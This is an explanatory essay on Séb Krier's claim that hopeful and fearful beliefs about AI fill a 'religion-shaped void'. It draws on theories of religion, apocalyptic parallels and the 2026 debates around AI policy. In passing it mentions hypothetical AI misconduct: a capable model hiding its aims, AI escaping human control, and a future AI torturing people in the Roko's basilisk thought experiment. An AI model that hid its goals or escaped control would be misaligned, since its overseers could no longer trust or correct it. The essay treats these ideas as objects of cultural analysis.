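# Séb Krier's claim that strong views for and against AI fill a religion-shaped void

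## What Krier wrote in June 2026, and who he is

Séb Krier leads policy development at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory. On 23 June 2026 he published a short post on X about the emotionally charged stories people tell about AI, both hopeful ones in which it transforms the world for the better and fearful ones in which it ruins or destroys it. Krier suggested that stories of either kind seem to fill a "religion-shaped void" in some people, an unmet need for the kind of purpose religion has provided.

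The post is part of a long dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies, including DeepMind, are trying to build it. Some people who follow the work closely think AGI could end poverty and disease, and some think it could cause human extinction. Either expectation could change how a person lives. Krier wrote about what might draw people to these expectations besides the evidence.

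### The post and its five claims

Brief as it is, the post holds five claims, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others:

1. The point stands whether or not the beliefs are accurate.
2. In many cases the stories fill a void of purpose or religion, among the hopeful and the fearful alike.
3. Without AI, the same people would be as anxious or as excited about something else.
4. There is an appetite for grand, totalizing narratives.
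5. This is not always a bad thing.

Krier set aside whether these views are accurate, which kept him out of the dispute over what AI will do. For example, an engineer who thinks AI may kill millions of people might find in that belief a direction her life had lacked. Krier's claim is about what the belief does for her, and it could be true whether or not the danger is real.

The void is the central idea of Krier's post. On this view, an enthusiast waiting for abundance and a campaigner dreading extinction may have the same need. Krier mentioned purpose and religion together, although a person can have either without the other.

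Krier also says that these people would otherwise be as anxious or excited about something else, which is a much stronger claim than that AI fills a void. AI might fill a void for the engineer that nothing else would have filled, perhaps because the subject suits her training. Another cause could have filled it equally well only if she was already prone to worry or hope before AI came along, and would have directed those feelings at whatever was at hand.

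A totalizing narrative is a story through which a person interprets nearly everything. A civil servant has one if she sees housing policy, her marriage and football as unimportant next to the arrival of AGI. Thinking that AI matters more than any other technology isn't enough, since she could think so and still judge each of these on its own terms. Krier did not think the appetite for such stories was always bad, so his post is not simply an insult, though a reader who has given up a career to work on AI risk may well take it as one.

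Krier wrote "in many cases" and "some people", but gave no proportion and offered no data. "Some people" would be true even if only one activist in fifty fitted the description, so an activist who doesn't fit it does not refute the claim. Because the wording is cautious, readers learn little about how common the pattern is.

Digg, a news aggregator, carried a much firmer summary, in which such stories attract advocates regardless of evidence. Krier had set aside whether the beliefs were accurate, but he had not accused the believers of ignoring evidence. Even if the engineer dropped her fear tomorrow after hearing a good argument, Krier could still be right about the purpose it had served for her. The summary also turned his hedged statement about some people into a flat one about advocates.

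The original post got few views. The philosopher Henry Shevlin replied about grand narratives, and the AI commentator Andrew Curran replied about the idea that another cause would serve equally well. The post is best read as an aside by somebody who knows the field.

### Who is for AI and who is against it

Krier wrote as if there were two sides. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) distinguished three groups and compared one manifesto-like text from each. It examined what future each text described, whose interests and values it put first, what role it gave science and technology, and how much room it left for people to change course.

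Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. The best-known group is "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. The movement's key text was the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in 2023 by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The manifesto says that more technology can solve any material problem and that "everything good is downstream of growth", and it treats regulators and sceptics as obstacles.

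People who fear extinction from AI believe that an AI far more capable than humans would pursue its own goals and wipe out humanity, on purpose or as a side effect. Their opponents often call them "doomers". Oldenburg and Papyshev took their text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and to build an "off switch" before they need one.

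Critical scholars of AI care about existing harms, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. Researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which supplied the text, want affected communities to have a say in technology and the right to refuse a harmful system even where engineers could build it.

Calling the last two groups "anti-AI" lumps together people who agree on rather little. Those who fear extinction assume, as Andreessen does, that AI will become enormously powerful, and they can accept that a well-designed AI would do great good. The critical scholars reject both his forecast and theirs as speculation. Other opponents belong to no school, such as the translator who has lost her clients, the family living beside a new data centre, and the illustrator who thinks AI art is theft. Krier did not say which of these people he meant.

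The plausibility of Krier's claim depends on whom he meant to include. An illustrator who has lost most of her commissions has an ordinary reason to be angry, which explains her view without a spiritual void. If Krier meant to include people like her, his claim looks weak. It is more plausible, but covers far fewer people, if he meant only those with a story about the fate of the species. People who are hopeful about AI are just as mixed. A programmer who likes her coding assistant is for AI in some sense, but she may only expect it to reduce bugs.

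Oldenburg and Papyshev do not settle how ordinary supporters of these camps think, because they present their study as a snapshot and manifestos are sweeping by design. They also argue that all three narratives treat the course of technology as fixed in advance. That seems a poor description of at least the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose researchers, by Oldenburg and Papyshev's own reading, think people can reshape AI or reject it.

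### From law to DeepMind

Krier began as a lawyer at Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. Around 2016 or 2017 he started reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on how a machine much cleverer than people might escape their control. He said in a 2026 podcast interview with Benzell and Fradkin, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, that the book was part of his reason for leaving the law. He has therefore been influenced himself by the kind of grand story about AI that he now writes about.

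Krier entered AI policy in 2018 at the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sebastien Krier (Seb)*, his profile at MATS, an AI safety fellowship programme. He became the office's head of regulation and led what the Knight First Amendment Institute, in its profile *Séb Krier*, calls the world's first comprehensive review of AI in the public sector. He then held a research post at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Centre before joining DeepMind.

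Benzell and Fradkin give Krier's present title as "AGI Policy Dev Lead", while the Foresight Institute's *Séb Krier* gives it as "Frontier Policy Development Lead". "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable AI systems, so the two titles probably describe the same job. He told Benzell and Fradkin that the job is largely analysis, meetings and memos on questions such as who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. His public writing is separate from that work, and he presents its views as his own.

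### What he expects from AI

Krier expects AGI to be useful, and he thinks too few people have described how. He tried to do so in his September 2025 essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The title refers to Ronald Coase, the economist who argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining cost little. Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent to bargain for them. A delivery lorry's agent could pay the residents of a street for the fumes, or find that another route costs less. The agents of ten thousand residents could instantly band together and name the price at which those residents would accept a factory's emissions.

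Some of the ideas in the June post appear in that essay. Krier wrote there of a "latent anxiety" that had taken over discussion of technology in ageing Western countries. He thought it was sometimes legitimate, but sometimes felt like "a continuation of existing Western pessimism". This suggests that the pessimism came first and was then directed at technology, which is close to what he wrote about AI nine months later. He also criticised both camps in one passage, objecting to "totalising, centralising proposals" for controlling AI and to the e/acc "free for all" that some people offer instead.

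By then his writing also used religious imagery. In the essay, he warned against picturing AGI as an "omniscient brain-God". In a post that appears in New Savanna's *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), he rejected the idea of AI as a single "Sand God". He wrote that AI was alien only in the way that a stock market or a vehicle licensing office is.

Krier doubts much of the case for extinction risk from AI. He told Benzell and Fradkin that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, has gone better than he would have guessed a decade ago. Older arguments involved a machine pursuing one goal at everyone's expense. He traces that intuition to game-playing systems, which did have a single goal, and thinks developers train today's language models differently enough to weaken that intuition. He grants that models still misbehave and denies thinking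 that "safety is a scam". He worries more about people misusing AI than about AI turning on people. He also concedes that this is hard to prove either way, because a critic can always answer that a capable model is hiding its aims.

In April 2026 Krier published *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* on his Substack, Technologik, explaining why he doubts there will be a sudden leap in AI. He argues that AI will speed up the development of better AI and may bring very high economic growth. But he says that when a laboratory has automated 95 per cent of a process, the remaining 5 per cent can limit its speed, and that courts, power grids and the habits of large organisations still slow the adoption of new systems. "As long as AIs are instruction-following, there are no runaway scenarios", he writes. Krier calls that condition his current assumption, and people who fear extinction from AI dispute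 it.

Krier is also concerned about safety. He wants the state to forbid anything that could let one person threaten civilisation, and he co-wrote a paper on the dangers of many limited AI agents that together reach general ability. The economist Tyler Cowen, at Marginal Revolution, called it "some of the most important work of our time". Krier is closer to the hopeful camp than the fearful one and works for a company that is building AI, so he is part of the debate he describes, which may or may not weaken his argument.

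### The pause meme of July 2026

A month after the post, Krier himself became the subject of a dispute. An OpenAI employee who writes on X as Roon had said that, if a coordinated global slowdown in AI capabilities were possible, he would "likely press that magic button". Krier replied with a meme on 25 July. According to Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates* and favours a pause, the meme shows two figures declaring "We must pause". One wears a hat representing the campaign group PauseAI, and the other wears one representing LessWrong, a web forum where many people discuss the risk of extinction. In a corner panel, a troll face holds a rifle against a purple background like the one in Krier's profile picture.

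Shapira objected that the meme undercut Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. In January, Bloomberg's Emily Chang had asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country would join. He said "I think so", but added that coordination would be hard. Shapira argued that outsiders could no longer tell where DeepMind stood. He also objected that the rifle pointed across the panel border at the face under the PauseAI hat, and that some viewers would see a threat.

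The complaint about Hassabis is weaker if Krier posts for himself, although that defence is less convincing when the joke is about the policy he is paid to work on. The complaint about the rifle does not depend on whether he was speaking for himself. Shapira called both matters fireable offences but said he was not pushing for Krier's dismissal.

Shapira also conceded that Krier had adapted an existing template, that the gun was in a separate panel, and that the post could be read as a harmless joke. He was happy to assume that Krier was "a fun guy blowing off steam" who meant nobody harm. By Monday 27 July, Krier had made his account, which had some 25,000 followers, private and had left the reply up.

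Shapira said he was following his show's rule of examining what a statement communicates and leaving the speaker's psychology alone. In June, Krier had instead set aside whether people's beliefs about AI were true and suggested why they might need those beliefs. The people in PauseAI hats had some reason to think he was talking about them.

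## What it means for a belief to work as a religion

Krier wrote of a "religion-shaped void" but did not define religion. Scholars have disagreed about its definition for more than a century, and under some of their definitions his claim makes no sense. Substantive definitions identify religion by what people believe, for example that there are gods, while functional definitions identify it by what it does for them, such as giving them a purpose or a community.

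### Religion as belief in spirits

In 1871, the English anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor proposed the best-known substantive definition of religion, "the belief in Spiritual Beings", in a chapter that the journal *Synkrētic* republished as *Animism* (2024). He meant it as a minimum definition, because European travellers kept reporting peoples with no religion, often in books that also described the spirits those peoples believed in. Felix de Azara, for example, denied that the native tribes of South America had any religion, but also mentioned that one of them buried weapons and clothing with the dead. Tylor thought such writers could recognise only an organised theology like their own, so his definition did not require a supreme god, idols, sacrifices or judgment after death.

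Other scholars found even this definition too narrow, because some forms of Buddhism involve no gods and most people count Buddhism as a religion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*, they widened it in the twentieth century to include impersonal powers such as karma and the Dao. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack's version covers things that nobody can observe and that nothing observable has produced. He meant it to include Allah and the Dao but exclude nations and economies.

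AGI fails Schilbrack's test as plainly as it fails Tylor's, because if it arrives, engineers will have made it and it will run on chips in buildings people can see. Some people talk about AI as if it were a god. But even when Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it "magical intelligence in the sky", he was talking about something his company hopes to build. Prohl (2026), in *AI and Religion*, takes his remark as a sign of AI's changing status.

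### Religion as what it does for people

In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim defined religion as a system of beliefs and practices about sacred things that unites its followers in a single moral community. He called that community a Church, whatever the faith. According to *Definition Of Religion* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, scholars often cite his definition as a mixture because it covers both religion's content (the sacred) and its function (uniting a community).

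Durkheim needed the idea of a Church to distinguish religion from magic. Magicians may call on the same spirits as priests, but their customers need never meet and share no common life. "The magician has a clientele, not a Church", he wrote. By this distinction, ten thousand people who pay for the same newsletter about AGI are a clientele, while a campaign group whose members eat together and judge one another's conduct is closer to a Church.

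In *Dynamics of Faith*, the theologian Paul Tillich started from the individual and defined faith as "the state of being ultimately concerned". He defined religion in much the same way in his lectures. A person's ultimate concern is the one for which she would sacrifice all others. It comes with an unconditional demand, a promise of complete fulfilment, and a threat of losing that fulfilment if she disobeys. Tillich's examples were God, the nation and worldly success. Someone devoted to success may have to give up friendships and convictions for it, and he faces the threat of social and economic defeat.

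The American sociologist J. Milton Yinger had a more demanding definition. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's entry *Yinger, John Milton*, people have a religion if they are concerned with the permanent problems of human existence, share rites and beliefs that offer a strategy for "ultimate victory", and belong to groups that teach them. Yinger was willing to count the faith that science and technology will solve all our problems. Andreessen's manifesto fits the definition fairly well, except that it has no rites. People who fear AI fit it less easily. A campaigner who thinks halting AI development would save humanity has a strategy for victory, but someone who is certain of extinction has none, and Yinger thought religion helped people overcome despair.

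Krier's claim needs a functional definition of religion, one based on what religion does for people. If religion were defined as belief in spirits, a forecast about AI could not fill the void it left. Krier paired religion with purpose, which is close to the sociologist Charles Cooley's view. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reports that Cooley defined religion in 1909 as a human need for life to seem rational and good. A functional definition also suits Krier's decision to set aside whether the views are accurate.

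Tillich would still have objected to the idea of a void. He criticized psychologists who derive faith from something else, usually fear, for assuming that the fear is more basic, which they cannot prove. The same objection applies to Krier's claim, because an observer can see that a belief about AI gives someone purpose without knowing whether she lacked purpose before.

### Pascal's abyss

The idea of a void is much older than these definitions. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal wrote in his *Pensées* that people had once known true happiness and now kept only an "empty trace" of it, which they tried in vain to fill with whatever was around them. He thought only God could fill this "infinite abyss", because it needed something infinite. His list of what people had put in God's place included the stars, cabbages, leeks, war and adultery. He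 added that some people look for the good in authority, some in scientific research and some in pleasure.

The phrase "God-shaped hole" came after Pascal. *Incorrect Pascal Quotes* (Groothuis, 2006) compares the popular phrase "God-shaped vacuum" with the real passage to show that Pascal never wrote it. *The God-Shaped Hole in the Human Soul* (Chesnut, 2005) calls "God-shaped hole" a modern paraphrase.

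Krier took the idea of an emptiness from Pascal, who found it in everyone and blamed humanity's fall from God. Krier saw it only in some people and gave no cause. Jones and Burge, whose findings appear in Why Evolution Is True's *Paul Bloom* (2026), report that the most thoroughly secular Americans do not miss religion. This casts doubt on Pascal's universal claim but is compatible with Krier's claim about "some people".

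Pascal and Krier also disagree about substitutes. Pascal thought every substitute fails, and he used that failure to argue for Christianity. Krier thought that AI does seem to fill the void and that some other cause would have stirred the same people just as much. Pascal would have accepted the second point. He wrote that once people have lost the true good, anything can seem equally good to them, even their own destruction, so he would have expected them to move from one substitute to the next. Tillich similarly warned that treating something finite, such as a nation, as ultimate leads to "existential disappointment", in which a person loses the centre of her life. Krier was more relaxed about substitutes and said the appetite for grand stories is not always a bad thing.

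### Communism and fascism as religions

In the 1930s and 1940s, several writers used the idea of a substitute faith to explain dictatorships. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin argued in *The Political Religions* (1938) that movements such as National Socialism had replaced God with the race or the state. In 1944 the French sociologist Raymond Aron used the term "secular religions" for doctrines that take the place of a vanished faith and promise salvation in this world through a future social order. Aron's account, like Krier's, starts from the absence of religious faith.

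Tillich thought extreme nationalism was an especially clear example of a belief working as a religion. When a group makes the nation its ultimate concern, he wrote, it must be ready to sacrifice health, family, truth and justice to it. Many scholars also think Marxism works as a religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one of them, Trevor Ling, who judged the literature supporting this view too large to dismiss easily. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz disagreed with this approach. He held that symbols and rituals that refer to no deeper order of reality are secular, however strongly people feel about them.

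Some scholars of religion now apply the term to AI. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, Scott and Klassen report that their colleague Suzanne van Geuns uses "AI secular religion" for cases in which people "assign miracles to a coming age". Her phrase fits people who are hopeful about AI better than those who fear it. The older comparison involved ruling parties that could control a citizen's schooling, work and newspapers, whereas someone who tires of an AI forum can leave. Aron's idea of salvation within history applies to AI more easily than Voegelin's picture of a state that people worship.

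### Is everything a religion?

If a religion is anything that does certain things for people, many things qualify. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in Slate Star Codex's *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015), after someone had called environmentalism a religion with sins (driving a gas-guzzler) and rituals (weekly recycling). He drew similar parallels for the least religious things he could think of. Medicine has white-robed priests and a yearly ritual, the physical. Even not stepping in front of buses has a commandment, a ritual (looking both ways) and holy places (crosswalks). If the definition includes road safety, calling belief in AGI a religion gives a reader very little information.

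Some of the academic definitions are just as loose. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, the sociologist Thomas Luckmann defined religion as the process by which a human animal becomes a self, which every society brings about in its members. On that definition nobody lacks a religion, so nobody could have a religion-shaped void. Tillich's view leads to nearly the same result, because he held that people can never be without an ultimate concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that finding religion everywhere is not a discovery when religion is defined this way.

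Prohl, a professor of religious studies at Heidelberg, argues that AI "has long since become a religion". She defines religion as a practice that makes assumptions beyond the verifiable seem plausible. Much of her evidence concerns people who ask chatbots for advice and come to treat the answers as authoritative. She grants that most of them would not call this religious, but says that does not matter for her analysis. By her definition, a man who treats a chatbot's advice about a quarrel with his brother as authoritative could be taking part in a religion without having any view about AI's future. Prohl may be right about him, but Krier's claim is about people with strong views for or against AI.

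Alexander did not think the objection settled the matter. He felt that some causes are more religious than others, judging by how much of a person's life they take up. He could imagine a wedding speech about a couple's shared passion for social justice, but not for abortion rights. He knew environmentalists whose friends were nearly all environmentalists, and doubted that many people had a social circle built on gun control. Even so, he preferred "belief-based community" to "religion", because people hear "religion" as an accusation of blind faith. Digg's summary of Krier's post describes advocates who believe regardless of evidence, which suggests that Alexander's concern was justified.

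Some philosophers treat religion as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a sample list of five features: belief in powers beyond the observable world, ethical norms, worship, benefits for those who take part, and a sense of being a distinct community. A group with any three is a borderline religion, and a group with all five is a clear one. A close-knit AI campaign group could have the norms, the benefits and the sense of being a distinct community, but so could the supporters of a football club. Neither group would count if the definition required belief in unobservable powers. Studying the campaign group can't settle whether to require it, so the choice has to depend on what the definition is for.

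### Five marks to look for

Krier's claim is about people, and two members of the same campaign group may need very different things from it, so a useful test would look at individuals. Yinger tried something like this. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, he asked people what they saw as the most important issue facing humanity, and whether they belonged to a group that existed because of it. He avoided asking about their religion, which makes people think of prayer and churches. In *A Structural Examination of Religion*, Yinger (1969) put questions of this kind to college students and found that those most concerned with ultimate questions were the most likely to belong to such groups.

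An interviewer could check for five marks, which draw on Durkheim, Tillich and Yinger:

1. **Purpose.** Asked what her life is for, the person gives an answer about AI.
2. **Daily life.** AI decides how she spends her evenings, money and holidays as well as her working hours.
3. **Community.** She belongs to a group that is held together by its view of AI and treats other people as outsiders.
4. **Duties.** Her view of AI has given her moral rules, and she feels guilty when she breaks them.
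5. **Distress when doubted.** A good argument against her view upsets her more than the subject itself would explain.

Religious people have all five to some degree, but so do many people with a demanding job or a political cause, so the comparison isn't very informative unless AI supplies most of them. The third is easy to find in AI circles. Singler and Eiviler (2025), in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, liken the quarrels between accelerationists and "Doomers" to divisions within some faiths. But quarrels between groups don't show how much any one member depends on their group.

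The fifth mark is probably the most informative, at least for people who are afraid. Someone who expects AI to kill her children should be delighted by good evidence that it won't. If she feels a loss instead, she was getting something from the fear. The mark is less informative for hopeful people, because a man with an incurable illness would be miserable to learn that AI won't cure it even if he hadn't built his life around the idea.

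### Five invented cases

Here is how five imaginary people would score.

| Person | Purpose | Daily life | Community | Duties | Distress when doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activist who has left her job and friends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Salaried safety researcher | Partly | At work only | Colleagues | Professional | No, relief |
| Illustrator angry at lost work | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
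| Investor who talks up AI | No | At work only | An audience | No | Only about money |
| Devout Christian who fears AI | No | No | Her church | From her faith | No |

The activist used to teach chemistry. She now shares a house with other campaigners, has stopped seeing her old friends, and thinks it wrong to pay for a chatbot. One evening a researcher half persuades her that extinction is very unlikely, and she panics. She fits Krier's description best of the five. But the first four marks might simply follow from what she believes. Someone who was sure that an asteroid would hit in five years might also give up teaching. Even the panic has an ordinary explanation, since she has given up a lot for her belief and would hate to have done so for nothing. And if she loved teaching and had plenty of friends before she became an activist, then her belief about AI now does for her what a religion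 might do, but it did not fill a void.

The safety researcher may hold the same view of the danger. She tests AI models for a laboratory, goes home at six and sings in a choir, and most of her friends have nothing to do with AI. If someone proved that the danger had passed, she would celebrate and look for other work. So the belief alone does not make a person fit Krier's description. Her case also shows a weakness in the marks, because her job would give anyone regular hours, colleagues and rules, as nursing does. An interviewer would learn more by asking about her weekends, or about what she did after changing jobs.

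The illustrator shows two of the marks of religion. She refuses on principle to use image generators, and she and her friends have cut off a colleague who does. In Alexander's game, they would be a sect and the colleague a heretic, but striking printers have treated strike-breakers in much the same way. Yinger's definition is more useful here because it separates the permanent problems of human existence from specific ones, and hers is specific. Proper payment for her work would probably end much of her anger. Drawing may also have given her life purpose, and if so, AI has left her with a void.

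The investor sounds the most religious of the five because he tells podcast audiences that AI will end disease, but he would sell his shares tomorrow if the price looked too high. The people who buy on his advice are a clientele in Durkheim's sense. Tillich would have looked for the investor's ultimate concern in something other than AI. In a lecture, Tillich described young people's anxiety about not being a success as a form of the old anxiety about divine condemnation. If the investor has that anxiety, success is his religion and AI is only a way to achieve it.

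The Christian is afraid that people will take moral guidance from machines instead of from God. Her Christianity has all five marks in full, and her fear of AI follows from that existing faith. On Tylor's definition, she is religious because she believes in God, not because of her opinion of AI. Her case shows that somebody can feel strongly about AI without having a void to fill. She would be harder to classify if her pastor began to preach that AI was a sign of the last days. Her fear would then be part of her worship, and an interviewer could no longer separate what her view of AI gave her from what her church gave her.

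## How stories about AI resemble religious stories

Most writers who liken beliefs about AI to religion rely on comparing stories, and few have asked believers about their daily lives. They compare what people expect from AI with what ancient prophets expected from God, and the two can look remarkably similar. Krier's claim is about what such a story does for the person who believes it, so the similarity supports him only if a story's structure reveals that effect.

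### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Many later comparisons build on the work of Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypses, the texts in which God reveals how the present world will end. Believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it.

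In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci details the same elements in popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In these books, the trouble with the world is the human body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, which Moravec called a "wanton loss of knowledge and function". Moravec and Kurzweil expect computing power to grow exponentially until machines overtake human intelligence, a moment known as the Singularity. They predict that people will then copy their minds into machines, live forever as software and recreate the dead, and that intelligence will spread outward until all the "dumb" matter of the universe can think.

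Nearly all the authors Geraci studied reject the God of the Bible. But Kurzweil thinks a "Law of Accelerating Returns" makes the Singularity inevitable, much as ancient believers thought God had fixed the course of history in advance. Geraci noted some exceptions. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains. The circle of authors was also small. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed these ideas.

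### Five steps, two stories

In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), the essayist Ruby Thelot adds the question of who will be saved, which Geraci's three elements leave out. Thelot describes apocalyptic stories as a way of sorting people. Together, Geraci and Thelot suggest five steps, which hopeful and fearful stories about AI follow to different degrees.

| Step | Ancient apocalypse | Hopeful AI story | Fearful AI story |
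|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt present | Evil rules and the faithful suffer | Bodies fail and people die | Companies are reckless, but ordinary life is worth keeping |
| Coming break | God intervenes | The Singularity | AI escapes human control |
| Judgement | God separates the good from the wicked | Usually none | None |
| Saved remnant | The faithful | Everyone, or everyone who can pay | Nobody |
| New world | God's kingdom | Abundance and immortality | None, unless researchers make AI safe |

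The hopeful story about AI fits the religious pattern well, except for the judgement in the middle. Kurzweil does not say that the Singularity will punish sceptics, and a cure for cancer would work for them too. Thelot finds a judgement anyway, because only people with money and access may get to upload their minds or leave the planet. That is a reasonable worry about inequality, but it is Thelot's criticism of the enthusiasts, who mostly talk as if everyone will benefit.

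The fearful story about AI fits the religious pattern less well. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract in ThePrint from a later book by Geraci, calls apocalyptic believers "fundamentally optimistic" because they expect a better world to follow this one. Geraci considers Hollywood's disaster films "eschatological" rather than apocalyptic, because they show the end without the new beginning. A forecast that AI will kill everyone also lacks a new beginning. It has no judgement either, since the AI kills the people who warned against it along with the people who built it.

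Most people who fear that AI will cause human extinction don't think it is bound to happen. Campaigners for a pause in AI development want governments to prevent the catastrophe, whereas early Christians didn't think any government could prevent the Last Judgement. The closest biblical parallel is probably Jonah's warning that God would destroy Nineveh, because God spared the city after its people repented.

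Some people who fear AI also hope for a new world. The political scientist Henry Farrell points out in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026) that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of halting AI development, hopes for perfect health and immortality. Thelot's version of the fearful story depends on hopes like these. In it, people face hardship and the danger of extinction first, then researchers work out how to make AI share human values, and an age of abundance follows. This story fits Yudkowsky's hopes fairly well, but not those of a mother who wants AI stopped so that her children can have lives much like her own.

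### "We believe", 113 times

Farrell compared both camps to religious sects in a 2023 essay for The Economist, which he republished as *The Singularity is Nigh!* He traced both to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the result might be delightful or awful. Kurzweil took up the delightful version, while Yudkowsky feared the awful one and started the "rationalist" movement, which aimed to improve human reasoning and stop AI from destroying humanity. Farrell compared the rationalists' debates about godlike machines to medieval disputes about the nature of angels.

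The rationalists also produced the one clear parallel to divine judgement. In a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk, a future AI tortures everyone who knew it was possible and did not help create it. Farrell calls this a modern version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the stakes are infinite.

Farrell's main example on the hopeful side was Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" and likened the text to the Nicene Creed, the statement of faith that many Christians recite in church. The manifesto lists "patron saints", starting with Based Beff Jezos, the online persona of a former Google engineer who says he founded e/acc. The e/acc movement describes itself as a "meta-religion". Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths and amount to murder. A few months earlier, he had called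 people who worry about extinction a "cult".

Some of this is better evidence than Geraci's parallels, because the believers chose the religious words themselves. But repetition is common in manifestos, and a political party could say "we believe" just as often. The list of saints is at least partly a joke, since it opens with a pun on the name of Amazon's founder. The word "meta-religion" is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that whoever wrote it wanted e/acc to do some of the things a religion does. Even so, e/acc may not do those things for a programmer who has put the label in her profile. Andreessen invests in technology companies, so he would have reason to praise AI whatever he felt about the meaning of life.

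### What a policymaker hears

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 410*, an issue of his newsletter, that many people go into AI policy for "fundamentally eschatological reasons" (Clark, 2025). They think that badly designed or badly managed AI could literally end the world. Clark added that they often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound" to a government.

He imagined a senior policymaker who thinks at breakfast about a land war in Europe and about inflation. She worries about China on the way to work, then reads a classified briefing on seventeen groups planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells her that "something akin to god is coming in two years" and that everyone will die unless she acts now.

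The line about God is Clark's caricature, so it does not show that anyone in AI policy worships a machine. Speaking for himself, he says only that these people mean what they say. Their requests to the policymaker are also quite worldly. She can restrict exports of computer chips, set up an institute to test AI models, negotiate promises from companies or pass a law. Each option requires money or loses her allies. After she has done it all, the young person thanks her for buying some time and says the really hard problems remain. People who can never do enough to be safe are familiar from the history of religion, but an engineer who asks for higher flood defences after every storm behaves in much the same way.

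### ChatGPT as an oracle

The comparison goes beyond stories about the end of the world. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat AI as a god or an oracle, and coined the word "GPTheology" for it. They searched six Reddit discussion boards, including r/singularity, r/Futurology and r/Christianity, for phrases on four themes: AI as a god, AI as a saviour, prophecies about AI, and prayer or ritual. They collected the top-ranked posts and up to ten comments on each, for a total of 2,051 texts.

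A language model then reduced the texts to 7,857 short statements with a religious or spiritual meaning. The researchers' software repeatedly merged the most similar statements, and the model summarized each merged group, until 29 groups remained. Finally, the researchers matched the main groups to parts of a religion, such as prophets, miracles, rituals and life after death.

They found people who hoped to escape death by uploading their minds and people who consulted ChatGPT as if it could not be wrong. Some had used AI to simulate conversations with dead relatives and called this a blessing. A popular thread on r/Christianity suggested that fusing human brains with AI could create the Antichrist. Cheres and colleagues compared a prompt to a prayer, a superintelligence to God, and a model's hidden workings to the mysteries of faith.

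The researchers also argued that the religious language had arisen "organically", because Reddit users chose it themselves. But they had searched for phrases such as "worship AI" and "AI god", so they would have found religious language however rare it was. They had also searched for "I ask AI for life advice", which many people could say without reverence. Several of their best examples are jokes. One user was always polite to the AI so that it would spare them when the revolution came, and another claimed to be ready to die for "the AI Goddess". The study shows a variety of this kind of talk but can't show how common it is.

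The simulated conversations with the dead come closest to showing what AI does for people. But they help with grief, and the bereaved, like the chatbot users Prohl describes, don't need to have a view about AI's future. Very few people have gone as far as Anthony Levandowski, a Silicon Valley engineer who founded a short-lived church in 2015 to bring about a "Godhead based on artificial intelligence".

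### Where the pattern comes from

In *Artificial Religion* (2026), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh attributes the resemblance to Western religious culture and universal existential aspirations, which he argues have shaped how people think about machines and why they think they need them. He calls the resulting religious patterns of thinking, which often go unnoticed, a cultural "grammar" of AI. The comparison fits because people follow the grammar of their language without choosing it, and often without being able to state the rules.

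If Coeckelbergh is right about culture, an atheist engineer in California may tell a story of salvation because she grew up among such stories, even if she has no void to fill. The existential aspirations he describes, which presumably include the wish not to die, are closer to Krier's void, but Coeckelbergh, like Pascal, thinks everyone has them.

Geraci found that Japanese writers on robots drew on Buddhism and Shinto, and that their stories did not involve the end of the world. Shinto priests often performed rituals for industrial robots when factories first brought them in. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots, like everything else, have the buddha-nature. Japanese engineers presumably want purpose and fear death about as much as American ones, so their stories probably differ because the two countries' religions taught different things. Geraci called the research on Japan a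 tentative first step.

### Coxon's resignation and the essays of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied, "Jacob is correct here", according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026).

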